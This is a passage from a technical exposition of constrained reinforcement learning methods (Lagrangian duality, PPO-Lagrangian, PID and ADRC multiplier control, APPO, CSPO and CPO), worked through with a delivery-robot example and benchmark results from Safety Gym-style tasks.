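The agent could earn the dual value by choosing between two policies at random before each episode. With probability 0.45 it would try to leave at every opportunity in that episode, and otherwise it would never try. If the dynamics were known, a policy that randomised at each step could match both the reward and the time away of this random choice. Here they aren't, and no such policy can match both. To match the time away when most attempts fail, it must try to leave on 42 per cent of its steps at home, but to match the reward when most attempts succeed, it must try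 on only 37 per cent. Ma and colleagues credit Zhengfei Zhang and others with a proof that the gap closes again if the agent may choose its policy at random before each episode. They also note that a method that adjusts λ during training may still find the best policy when the gap is positive.

### Can a weighted reward replace the limit?

The zero duality gap means that, at λ*, the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the best feasible return. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that the best feasible policy is among the policies that reach this value. A designer who knows the dynamics might therefore hope to find λ* once and train the agent on r − λ*c, with no further attention to the limit.

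The plan fails because not every policy that reaches the highest value solves the constrained problem. At λ* = 4/3, both of the robot's routes are worth 4.67 after subtracting λ* times their cost, so every probability p of driving fast gets the same score, including p = 1, which incurs twice the permitted cost, and p = 0, which earns only 6. A lower λ makes the robot always drive fast and a higher one makes it always drive slowly, so no value of λ singles out p = 1/3.

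The weighted reward doesn't contain enough information to identify the right policy. For any limit d between 1 and 4, the robot's λ* is 4/3, but the best p is (d − 1)/3. An agent is therefore trained on the same reward, r − (4/3)c, whether the limit is 2, where the best p is 1/3, or 3, where it is 2/3.

Szepesvári calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy wins equally often on average. But a player who always chooses rock will soon lose to an opponent who adapts. Likewise, the solution of a constrained problem must be a policy that an opponent who sets λ cannot exploit by changing it.

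Finally, the designer would need to know λ* before training, although it depends on the transition probabilities that the agent is supposed to learn. Suppose the fast route turns out to cost 3 rather than 4. λ* is then 2, but if the designer has fixed λ at the old value of 4/3, the reward minus the weighted cost is 6 for the fast route and 4.67 for the slow one. The robot therefore always drives fast and exceeds its limit by 1, even though the fast route is safer than expected. A designer who had specified the limit instead of λ would not have needed to revise it.

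Even so, researchers often infer from a zero duality gap that the learned policy will be optimal. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) says that the usual method, training on r − λc while adjusting λ, is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy because the gap is zero. The abstract of the zero-gap paper encouraged this reading by claiming convergence to the optimal solution, but the paper's theorem concerns the value of the dual function, not the policy. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote that such methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy. The multiplier can keep oscillating around λ*, and the policy switches back and forth with it.

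### Policies that have to randomise

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. An agent on the right stays there and earns +1 on both. The agent must keep the second return at or above 0. For simplicity, γ is 0, so only the first step counts.

If the agent starts on the left with probability β > 1/2, the best policy stays there with probability (2β − 1)/β, which is 1/3 for β = 0.6 and 2/3 for β = 0.75. The best policy therefore randomises, and it changes with the starting distribution. The Lagrange multiplier does not change, because a weight of 1 on the second reward makes staying and moving equally good for every β between 1/2 and 1.

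This explains why weighted rewards often fail. Like any finite MDP, the weighted problem has a deterministic optimal policy. If every solution of the constrained problem is randomised, the weighted problem at λ* must have at least two optimal policies, one randomised and one deterministic, and the deterministic one does not solve the constrained problem.

Designers sometimes have good reasons to forbid randomness. Szepesvári mentions websites, where it is hard to justify choosing at random what a customer sees. For the delivery robot, the ban reduces the best return from 7.33 to 6. It can also make the problem much harder to solve, because deciding whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Eugene Feinberg's proof turns a map of N towns into a decision problem and gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it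 leaves the first town. A non-random policy earns exactly 1/(1 − γ^N) only if it returns to the first town every N steps, and so visits every town once per tour. Finding such a tour is a classic NP-hard problem. With randomisation allowed and a single discount factor, the same question can be answered with a linear program.

### Making the price part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the failure with a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

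We can replace the two requirements with weights, so that the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a region's weight for each step in that region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can, which leaves half its time for the two regions, so at least one gets less than a third. If either weight is above 1, the agent ends up staying permanently in a region with the highest weight. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent can't learn from it which policy is better.

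Their remedy is to let the price keep moving after training. The policy takes λ as an extra input, alongside the state. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and teaches the policy to maximise r − λc for each. In use, the agent updates λ at regular intervals:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost since the last update − d)),

where η is a step size.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.1, updates λ every day, and each route always incurs exactly its expected cost. The robot takes the fast route while λ is below 4/3, and each fast day raises λ by 0.2. After seven fast days λ is 1.4, so the robot takes the slow route, which lowers λ by 0.1. It soon repeats a three-day cycle of one fast day and two slow ones. Its average cost approaches 2 and its average reward approaches 7.33, even though it never picks a route at random.

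In this run, the multiplier tracks the total cost so far in excess of the limit, which equals λ/η. Since λ never rises above 1.5, the robot never accumulates more than 15 near-collisions beyond the limit, and most of that excess comes in the first week. Sauté RL also adds a number to the state, but that number tracks the budget left in one episode, whereas λ carries the excess forward indefinitely.

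Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run average meets every requirement. They also prove that the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a step's cost and the limit. For the robot, that is 0.2. The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour over time, not any single policy, so an engineer can't freeze λ at deployment, and the agent has to keep measuring its costs afterwards.

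In the main experiment, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs, of 200,000 steps each, met all four requirements. This is good evidence that the method can satisfy several constraints at once, but the task had no reward beyond the requirements, so it didn't test the claim about near-optimal reward. On a simpler task with two regions, an ordinary method that retrained a single policy as λ changed reacted slowly. Its multiplier crossed the threshold after about 382,000 rounds, but its policy didn't switch until about 390,000. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) adapts the idea to networks of agents that agree on the multipliers by exchanging messages with their neighbours.

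### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. If it is right, any cost limit can be restated as a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that a cost limit can violate two of these axioms.

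A cost limit can violate Independence, which says that if you prefer A to B, you must still prefer A when you mix both, at the same odds, with some third option C. Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its depot, at no reward and no cost. Under a limit of 2, its owner prefers the slow route to the fast one, which is infeasible. Mixing each route half and half with the depot gives a fast mixture that earns 5 at a cost of 2 and a slow mixture that earns 3 at a cost of 0.5. Both are feasible, so the owner now prefers the fast one.

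The other is Continuity, which requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The owner prefers the slow route to the depot, and the depot to the infeasible fast route. But no mixture of the two routes is exactly as good as the depot, which earns 0. If the slow route has a share of at least two thirds, the mixture is feasible and earns at least 6, so it is better than the depot. With any smaller share it is infeasible, and so worse.

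A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the goal itself is at fault. Once a coin toss has sent the robot down the fast route, its expected cost that day is twice the limit, and an owner who applied the limit afresh would call it back. On this view, the owner would be more coherent if they decided how bad a near-collision is and put that number in the reward. The reply is strong if the owner cares about each trip separately, but weaker if the limit applies to a total over many days, as with a monthly energy allowance, because the owner then wants to control the mixture. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a similar doubt about Independence, which also excludes some common attitudes to risk.

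Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as the constrained goal "maximise one return while another stays above a threshold". A single reward can do this only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. A weaker requirement is only that the right policy be optimal. They concede that some reward meets this requirement for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but the designer may already need to know the policy to construct that reward. They prefer the stricter requirement because agents in complex environments seldom reach the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

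The hypothesis still partly holds in practice. If the weighted problem has only one optimal policy at λ*, that policy also solves the constrained problem. Even if it has several, a designer can choose a slightly higher multiplier and accept a policy whose cost falls below the limit. The robot then loses 1.33 in reward because it has only two routes, but in a problem with thousands of non-random policies, the nearest feasible one may be almost as good as the best mixture. A hard budget for each episode is also easier to express as a reward than a limit on the average, as Sauté RL shows.

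Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with cost limits, but still recommends that researchers prioritize single-reward problems. Gradient methods developed for one reward carry over to constrained problems, as long as another part of the algorithm keeps adjusting the Lagrange multiplier.

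## Learning the policy and the multiplier together

PPO-Lagrangian is the standard way to learn a policy and its multiplier λ together. It is PPO with a second value network and a one-line update for λ, and researchers compare most newer methods with it. Sootla and colleagues credit Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei with the first implementation, in 2019.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Training repeats five steps.

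1. The agent runs its current policy and records every state, action, reward and cost. The average cost of an episode serves as the estimate of J_C.
2. The algorithm fits one value network to the rewards and another to the costs.
3. It computes the advantages A_R and A_C and combines them into A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
4. It makes several passes over the data with PPO's clipped objective, using A as the advantage.
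5. It updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning the policy and the multiplier together takes only small changes to PPO's code. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran 500 rounds of 20,000 steps each, with the multiplier λ starting at 0.001 and η = 0.035.

Suppose the delivery robot is tossing its coin (p = 0.5) and λ is 1. The fast route has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5, so A = (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25. The policy update therefore makes the fast route more likely, although the robot's cost of 2.5 is already over the limit of 2. With η = 0.1, step 5 then raises λ only to 1.05. The update would make the fast route less likely only if λ were above 4/3. At λ = 2, for example, A would be −0.33.

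The two value networks are useful because λ keeps changing. A single network trained on r − λc would have to learn that the coin toss is worth 5.5 when λ is 1 and 3 when λ is 2. The separate values, 8 for reward and 2.5 for cost, stay the same. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use two networks for this reason. They also divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ, which keeps the size of a policy update steady. At λ = 100, this changes the fast route's combined advantage from −148 to −1.47.

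Implementations differ in what they clip. Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost surrogates separately. For cost, the cautious choice is the larger of the clipped and unclipped terms.

### Slow multipliers: RCPO and NPG-PD

The five steps don't guarantee that the policy and λ will converge. RCPO (reward constrained policy optimization), by Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor, has a proof that they do under certain assumptions. It trains on r − λc with a single value network, updating that network fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. Because λ changes so slowly, the policy has time to adapt before λ moves noticeably.

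This proof requires the multiplier to change slowly, and Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. If the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.01, an always-fast policy raises λ by 0.02 per round, so λ needs 67 rounds to pass 4/3, and each of those rounds exceeds the limit by 2. The guarantee is also only local, as Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so RCPO may end at a policy that no small change improves but that is far from the best.

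They contrast it with NPG-PD (natural policy gradient primal-dual), which Dongsheng Ding and three colleagues published in 2020 with a proof of global convergence. NPG-PD replaces the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher matrix from TRPO. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the matrix drops out and the update becomes

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( κ(A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) ),

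where κ is a step size. The two routes differ by 4 in reward advantage and by 3 in cost advantage, so each update multiplies the robot's odds of driving fast by exp(κ(4 − 3λ)). With κ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the odds grow by about half in each round. The theorem bounds the average shortfall in reward and the average violation over all rounds, so it doesn't say that the final policy is good.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

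The two routes show how the average policy differs from the final one. If PPO fully optimises the policy in each round, λ rises by 2η after each always-fast policy and falls by η after each always-slow one. Training therefore settles into the same cycle as the robot that kept updating λ while in use, with one fast round for every two slow ones, an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 7.33.

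None of the policies in this sequence has that cost or that reward. The engineer gets a policy that exceeds the limit by 2 if training stops after a fast round, or one that gives up 1.33 in reward if it stops after a slow round. More training doesn't help, and a smaller η only lengthens the first climb to 4/3.

The multiplier's best response is just as extreme. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so for a fixed policy, the λ that minimises it is 0 when the cost is under the limit and the largest permitted value when the cost is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang", a control engineer's term for a switch with only two settings. They note that adding an entropy bonus, a common way to keep a policy random, doesn't remove this behaviour.

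Neural networks change gradually, so in practice the switching becomes a smooth oscillation. Suppose each update changes the robot's probability p by 0.01 times the slope of the Lagrangian in p, which is 4 − 3λ, and changes λ by 0.01 times J_C − 2. If p starts at its ideal value of 1/3 and λ starts slightly too low, at 1, then p and λ both oscillate with a period of about 209 updates.

| Update | Probability of fast route | Cost (limit 2) | λ (ideal 1.33) |
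|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 52 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 105 | 0.33 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 157 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 209 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |

The policy is at its most dangerous at update 52, just as the multiplier λ reaches its correct value. The cost has been over the limit since the start, so λ has been rising, but until now it was too low to keep p from rising too. λ then overshoots because it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does.

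Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, to press buttons. They explain it using a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, which showed that the plain Lagrangian updates behave like an oscillator. Curvature in the objective and the constraint damps the oscillation. The robot's reward and cost are both linear in p, so they have no curvature and the oscillation never dies down.

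### PID control

To a control engineer, λ is a dial and d is the reading that the dial should produce. The plain update adds up all past deviations from the limit, which engineers call integral control. It is good at removing a steady error and bad at reacting quickly. Thermostats and cruise controls often add a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The combination is PID control, and Stooke and colleagues apply it to λ. After each round they compute

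Δ = J_C − d,
I ← max(0, I + Δ),
D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C),
λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the plain update with η = K_I. The derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it does not impede decreases.

Suppose the robot's cost rises from 2.5 to 2.8, the running sum I was 0.5, and the gains are K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 1. Then Δ is 0.8, I becomes 1.3 and D is 0.3, so λ is 0.8 + 0.13 + 0.3 = 1.23. With the integral term alone, λ would be 0.13. If the cost falls to 1.9 in the next round, λ drops to 0.02.

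The proportional term supplies the missing friction. Write x for the robot's excess cost J_C − 2 and κ for the step size of the policy. In the gradual model above, with a proportional term added,

x″ + 9κK_P·x′ + 9κK_I·x = 0,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring. The middle term is friction, and it is zero without K_P. The oscillation disappears altogether once K_P is at least (2/3)·√(K_I/κ), which is 2/3 for the step sizes in the table.

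Stooke and colleagues tested their controllers on Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite of simulated robots that must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. On most of its tasks, the plain update made the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in a goal-reaching task for the Doggo robot, with a cost limit of 50. Without a proportional term, a larger K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they vanished, as the spring equation predicts. The larger K_I also lowered the reward because of noise, which the equation leaves out. With K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from one round to the next, and the policy had little chance to learn the task. Adding a proportional term allowed a smaller K_I, which kept λ steadier.

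They scored each run by its strong violation, the sum of violations over training, with safe rounds not offsetting unsafe ones. On all four tasks they examined closely, proportional control lowered this sum for every K_I below 0.1, with each data point averaged over four runs. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button task and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

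Stooke and colleagues also correct for the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same but λ* grows tenfold, so gains that worked before become too small. To prevent this, they multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖. For the robot this ratio is 4/3 at every p, so the ideal multiplier becomes exactly 1 whatever the units of reward. On a simple navigation task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, this correction made learning curves that had differed greatly almost coincide.

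Later evidence on PID is mixed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID often fails to beat the plain update in practice. Belouadah and colleagues found that PPO with PID recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks, but also spent more rounds over the limit on seven of the nine. These two results are compatible, because a controller that holds the cost close to the limit may often cross it slightly through noise alone, and in a count of violations a small excess counts as much as a large one.

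The gains are harder to choose when there are several cost limits. *LOCU* (2026) reports a test of PID with settings similar to those of Stooke and colleagues. Only a narrow range of K_I, around 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. All the limits act on the same policy network, so changing one multiplier also disturbs the costs that the others are meant to control.

### ADRC: a moving target and an estimate of disturbances

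*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a newer technique from control engineering.

The target no longer starts at d. Early policies are often far over the limit, and a controller that tries to close the whole gap at once overreacts. ADRC therefore tracks a reference r(t) that starts at the current cost and glides down to the limit. If the robot starts at a cost of 4 that is neither rising nor falling, the reference is

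r(t) = 2 + 2(1 + ct)·e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, the target is 3.47 after 10 units of time, 2.81 after 20 and 2.08 after 50. The method therefore accepts some violation early on, in the hope of less violation overall.

ADRC also keeps a running estimate of everything that pushes the cost up or down apart from λ, such as sampling noise and the policy's own drift, and sets λ to cancel it. A gain ω determines how fast this estimate adapts. After some algebra, the whole rule becomes

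λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(J_C − r) + (k_d + ω)(J_C′ − r′) + ωk_p ∫(J_C − r) dt − r″,

with negative values again replaced by zero. This is a PID rule with a moving target and one extra term, and ω ties its three gains together. The algorithm calculates a lower bound for ω from recent changes in cost, so the engineer doesn't have to choose it.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC reduces the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent, their size by up to 89 per cent and the average cost by up to 67 per cent. They tested the method with four base algorithms: PPO, TRPO, and two that reuse old experience, DDPG and TD3. The gains vary widely, as a selection of their results shows. Each figure in the selection is the percentage of training episodes that exceeded a cost limit of 25.

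| Task and base algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton, PPO | 89.8 | 85.1 | 50.2 |
| CarCircle, PPO | 46.7 | 52.8 | 21.4 |
| RacecarPush, PPO | 57.9 | 70.8 | 47.3 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| CarButton, DDPG | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| RacecarButton, TD3 | 72.5 | 86.0 | 84.5 |

The improvement is large and fairly consistent with PPO and TRPO, but sometimes absent with DDPG and TD3. The paper's tables also contain an error. For three of the four base algorithms, one table lists under CarPush the same figures that another lists under CarGoal, and it swaps the plain and PID rows for DDPG and TD3. ADRC has the lowest violation rate in those figures under either reading.

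ADRC is safer partly because it keeps the cost well below the limit. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, ADRC with TRPO cut the violation rate from 39.3 per cent under PID to 0.9 per cent, but the reward fell by a quarter, from 1,448 to 1,081. The average cost was 12, less than half the cost limit. On Swimmer, by contrast, ADRC with TRPO achieved a higher reward than PID and broke the limit less often.

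The engineer still has to choose c, k_p and k_d. Zhang and colleagues call the method robust because every value they tried on RacecarGoal beat the plain update, but with PPO the violation rate ranged from 20 per cent for k_p = 0.01 to 33 per cent for 0.1 and 70 per cent for 1. PID's rate was 79 per cent, but it used the same gains for every task, so a tuned PID controller might have come closer to these rates.

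### APPO's quadratic term

PID and ADRC change how λ moves and leave the policy's objective alone. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective. Their method, APPO, maximises

J_R − (σ/2) · max(0, λ/σ + J_C − d)²

and then sets λ ← max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)). Optimisers have used such "augmented Lagrangians" since 1969. The slope of the squared term shows that the policy faces an effective price of max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)), which responds to the current cost immediately. The price also starts to act before any violation, once the cost is within λ/σ of the limit. With λ = 1 and σ = 2, the robot begins to pay for cost at 1.5 and pays a price of 2 at a cost of 2.5.

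For the delivery robot with σ = 2, the slope of the objective in p is 4 − 3(λ + 2(3p − 1)). Starting from λ = 0, the slope is zero at p = 0.56, so the first policy already randomises. Its cost is 2.67, and the update sets λ to 0 + 2 × 0.67 = 4/3, which is the right value. In the second round the slope is zero only at p = 1/3. The method therefore finds the best policy in two rounds, and an engineer can deploy that single policy.

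The plain Lagrangian is a straight line in p, and the squared term turns it into a curve with a single peak. No reward on individual actions could do the same, because the square applies to the policy's average cost, not to the cost of any one trip.

On real tasks, APPO has to estimate J_C from samples and takes only a few PPO steps per round. Dai and colleagues prove that some finite σ gives the same solutions as the original problem, and that near the optimum the remaining violation is about (λ* − λ)/σ, so a larger σ makes violations smaller. APPO starts with a modest σ and multiplies it by a constant factor whenever the violations are too large.

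They compared the methods on a task in which a four-legged robot must run under a speed limit. All of them eventually satisfied the limit, but APPO's cost settled at the limit, while the plain Lagrangian method's cost oscillated around it, with λ lagging behind. FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, stopped oscillating after about 200 rounds because it caps λ, though a cap also weakens the constraint if λ* is above the cap. APPO's cost also settled at each of three different limits. On harder tasks, its control was less precise than the paper suggests. On a navigation task with a limit of 25, its mean cost was 24.3, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 19.7.

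Quadratic terms may not be enough when there are many multipliers. If every state has its own limit, a second neural network has to supply a value of λ for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that APPO's correction did little to stabilize such a network and often lowered the policy's reward. When the network raises λ in a dangerous state, it also tends to raise it in safe states nearby, and later training can remove a penalty that is still needed. Their method keeps the quadratic term, uses the update above to calculate a target λ for each state, and trains the network to reproduce those targets, as in supervised learning.

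### CSPO's correction for steepness

In APPO, the same number σ sets both the immediate correction and how fast λ changes. Belouadah and colleagues argue that sharing σ in this way can make λ grow too fast and bring the oscillations back. Their method, CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimization), separates the two and adjusts the correction according to how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters.

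Let g(θ) = J_C − d be the violation and ∇g its gradient. For a small change Δθ in the parameters,

g(θ + Δθ) ≈ g(θ) + ∇g·Δθ.

The shortest step that brings the right-hand side to zero is Δθ = −g∇g/‖∇g‖². Its length is g/‖∇g‖, so a policy on a gentle slope has further to go than one on a steep slope with the same violation. Gradients are noisy, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation. The penalty

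q(θ) = (α/2) · w · max(0, g(θ))², with w = 1/‖∇g‖²,

has exactly this shortened step as its downhill gradient, if we treat w as a constant. Adding q to the ordinary Lagrangian gives a policy gradient of

∇J_R − (λ + αw·max(0, g))·∇g.

The bracketed term is the effective multiplier. It equals λ when the policy is safe and jumps as soon as the policy breaks the limit, before λ itself has adjusted.

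For the coin-tossing robot, g is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.75, so w is 1.78. With α = 0.3, the effective multiplier is λ + 0.27. At p = 0.9, the violation is 1.7, but the gradient is only 0.27 because p barely responds to θ near its upper end. This makes w 13.7 and the effective multiplier λ + 7.0. One full correction step with α = 0.3 would take p from 0.9 to 0.58. With α = 1, it would take p to 0.02, far past the limit, because the straight-line approximation doesn't account for the slope steepening as p falls. In practice, CSPO takes much smaller steps, stops a round early if the policy has moved too far, clips w and averages it over rounds. It computes w once per round, which requires one extra gradient.

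CSPO's penalty is zero for every feasible policy, so CSPO has the same solutions as the original problem. APPO, by contrast, also penalizes policies whose cost is below the limit. At λ = 4/3, every p from 0 to 1/3 gives the robot the same score under CSPO, while APPO's objective is highest only at p = 1/3.

Belouadah and colleagues trained each method five times on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, and measured how well it recovered from violations. Time to safety is the number of rounds from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. Violation frequency is the share of rounds over the limit, counted after the first 30 per cent of training. Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. In the table, the first figure is the time to safety and the second the number of rounds over the limit.

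| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 | 4.1 / 116 | 3.1 / 66 |
| PointButton | 5.1 / 83 | 5.0 / 125 | 5.2 / 145 | 3.7 / 104 |
| CarGoal | 7.2 / 141 | 6.1 / 148 | 4.4 / 135 | 4.2 / 117 |
| CarButton | 11.8 / 214 | 12.3 / 108 | 5.0 / 142 | 4.5 / 116 |
| Ant | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 | 4.6 / 139 | 5.2 / 123 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 / 140 | 6.5 / 124 | 4.2 / 135 | 4.9 / 101 |
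| HalfCheetah | 26.3 / 110 | 9.3 / 118 | 3.2 / 84 | 8.2 / 40 |
| Hopper | 20.7 / 83 | 9.5 / 114 | 3.0 / 129 | 2.3 / 13 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 / 28 | 12.8 / 116 | 5.2 / 25 | 4.4 / 20 |

CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks and APPO on the other three. Both recovered clearly faster than PPO-Lagrangian, except on PointButton, where APPO was no faster. This is good evidence that an immediate correction shortens violations. The evidence for the steepness factor w is weaker, because APPO also differs from CSPO in other ways, and its lead over CSPO on HalfCheetah is large. Even CSPO spent more than 100 rounds over the limit on five tasks.

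Reward preservation is less informative because it was close to 1 for most methods on most tasks, with exceptions such as 0.82 for PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper. It is also unreliable when returns are small, because it is a ratio. On CarButton, where CSPO's final return was only 0.7, its reward preservation score was 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.35.

Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in CSPO. It relies on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to get when costs are rare or change abruptly. It also adds the parameter α, whose best value depends on the task, and they used 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. Setting α automatically to the violation divided by the cost limit, capped at 1, controlled cost about as well but didn't consistently improve the reward.

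### Sensitivity to λ and the learning rates

PPO-Lagrangian's results depend on the initial value of λ and its learning rate. Belouadah and colleagues tested four values of each. A high initial value often left PPO-Lagrangian too cautious, and a low one could lead to long violations or oscillation. CSPO reached similar returns and costs for initial values from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 it too became overcautious and never used its full budget. Changing the learning rate mostly affected the early rounds of CSPO, but made PPO-Lagrangian's cost swing more widely.

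The best learning rate for the policy depends on λ. Chen and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian to drive a simulated car, with λ fixed at 1 or 5 and five runs per setting. At λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the policy over its cost limit. At λ = 5, the lower rate worked better. λ normally changes during training, so no constant learning rate is best throughout.

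They attribute this to the combined objective curving more sharply as λ grows. If L_R and L_C bound how fast the gradients of reward and cost can change, the corresponding bound for the Lagrangian is L_R + λL_C. They derive two learning rates from this bound, one proportional to 1/(L_R + λL_C) and the other to the square of that fraction. The derivation assumes that the objective has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which they concede is generally false in reinforcement learning. In tests on four tasks, rates that fell as λ rose still matched or beat constant ones and made training more stable.

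If L_R and L_C are equal, the first of these rates is proportional to 1/(1 + λ), the same factor by which Stooke and colleagues multiply the gradient. Scaling the learning rate and scaling the gradient aren't always interchangeable in practice. Adam, the optimiser that many implementations use, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so it can undo much of a change in the gradient's scale but not a change in the learning rate.

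## Building the constraint into each policy update

PPO-Lagrangian raises λ only after a policy has run and broken the limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, estimates a new policy's cost before the agent runs it and looks for the best update whose estimated cost is within the limit. It remains a reference point for newer work such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

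If π_k is the current policy, each CPO update solves

maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ] over π,

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

Both averages E are over states from the old policy and actions from the new one, so the algorithm can estimate them from data it already has. Under the cost condition, the current cost plus the predicted change must not exceed the limit. The KL condition is TRPO's trust region, with the new policy as the first argument of the divergence.

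Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability p = 0.2, so its cost is 1.6. With δ = 0.01 and exact estimates, the trust region allows the first update to raise p to about 0.26 and the second to about 0.32. It would allow the third to reach 0.39, but the cost condition stops p at 1/3. The robot reaches the best feasible policy without breaking the limit. CPO calculates λ from scratch in every update, and λ is 0 in the first two, when the cost condition has no effect, and 4/3 in the third.

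### How much the worst-case bound guarantees

The robot's predictions are exact because it has only one state. In longer tasks, the true change in cost is

J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

with states from the new policy. The surrogate takes them from the old policy instead. Achiam and colleagues prove that this substitution changes the answer by at most

2γε/(1 − γ)² · (average total variation distance),

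where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is never more than √(KL/2), a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. Since the trust region caps the average KL divergence at δ, a CPO update satisfies

J_C(π_(k+1)) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

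With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the possible excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. Benchmarks often use a limit of 25. If a step never costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so a bound of 165 rules out nothing. To reduce the excess to 2.5 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.000003. (In practice ε also shrinks as the two policies get closer, so the requirement is somewhat milder.)

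The bound is a reason to keep updates small, but it doesn't guarantee that each update stays within the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost. This update would never break the limit if the starting policy was feasible and the estimates were exact. They don't use it because its steps could be very small when γ is close to 1.

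### Second derivatives and recovery steps

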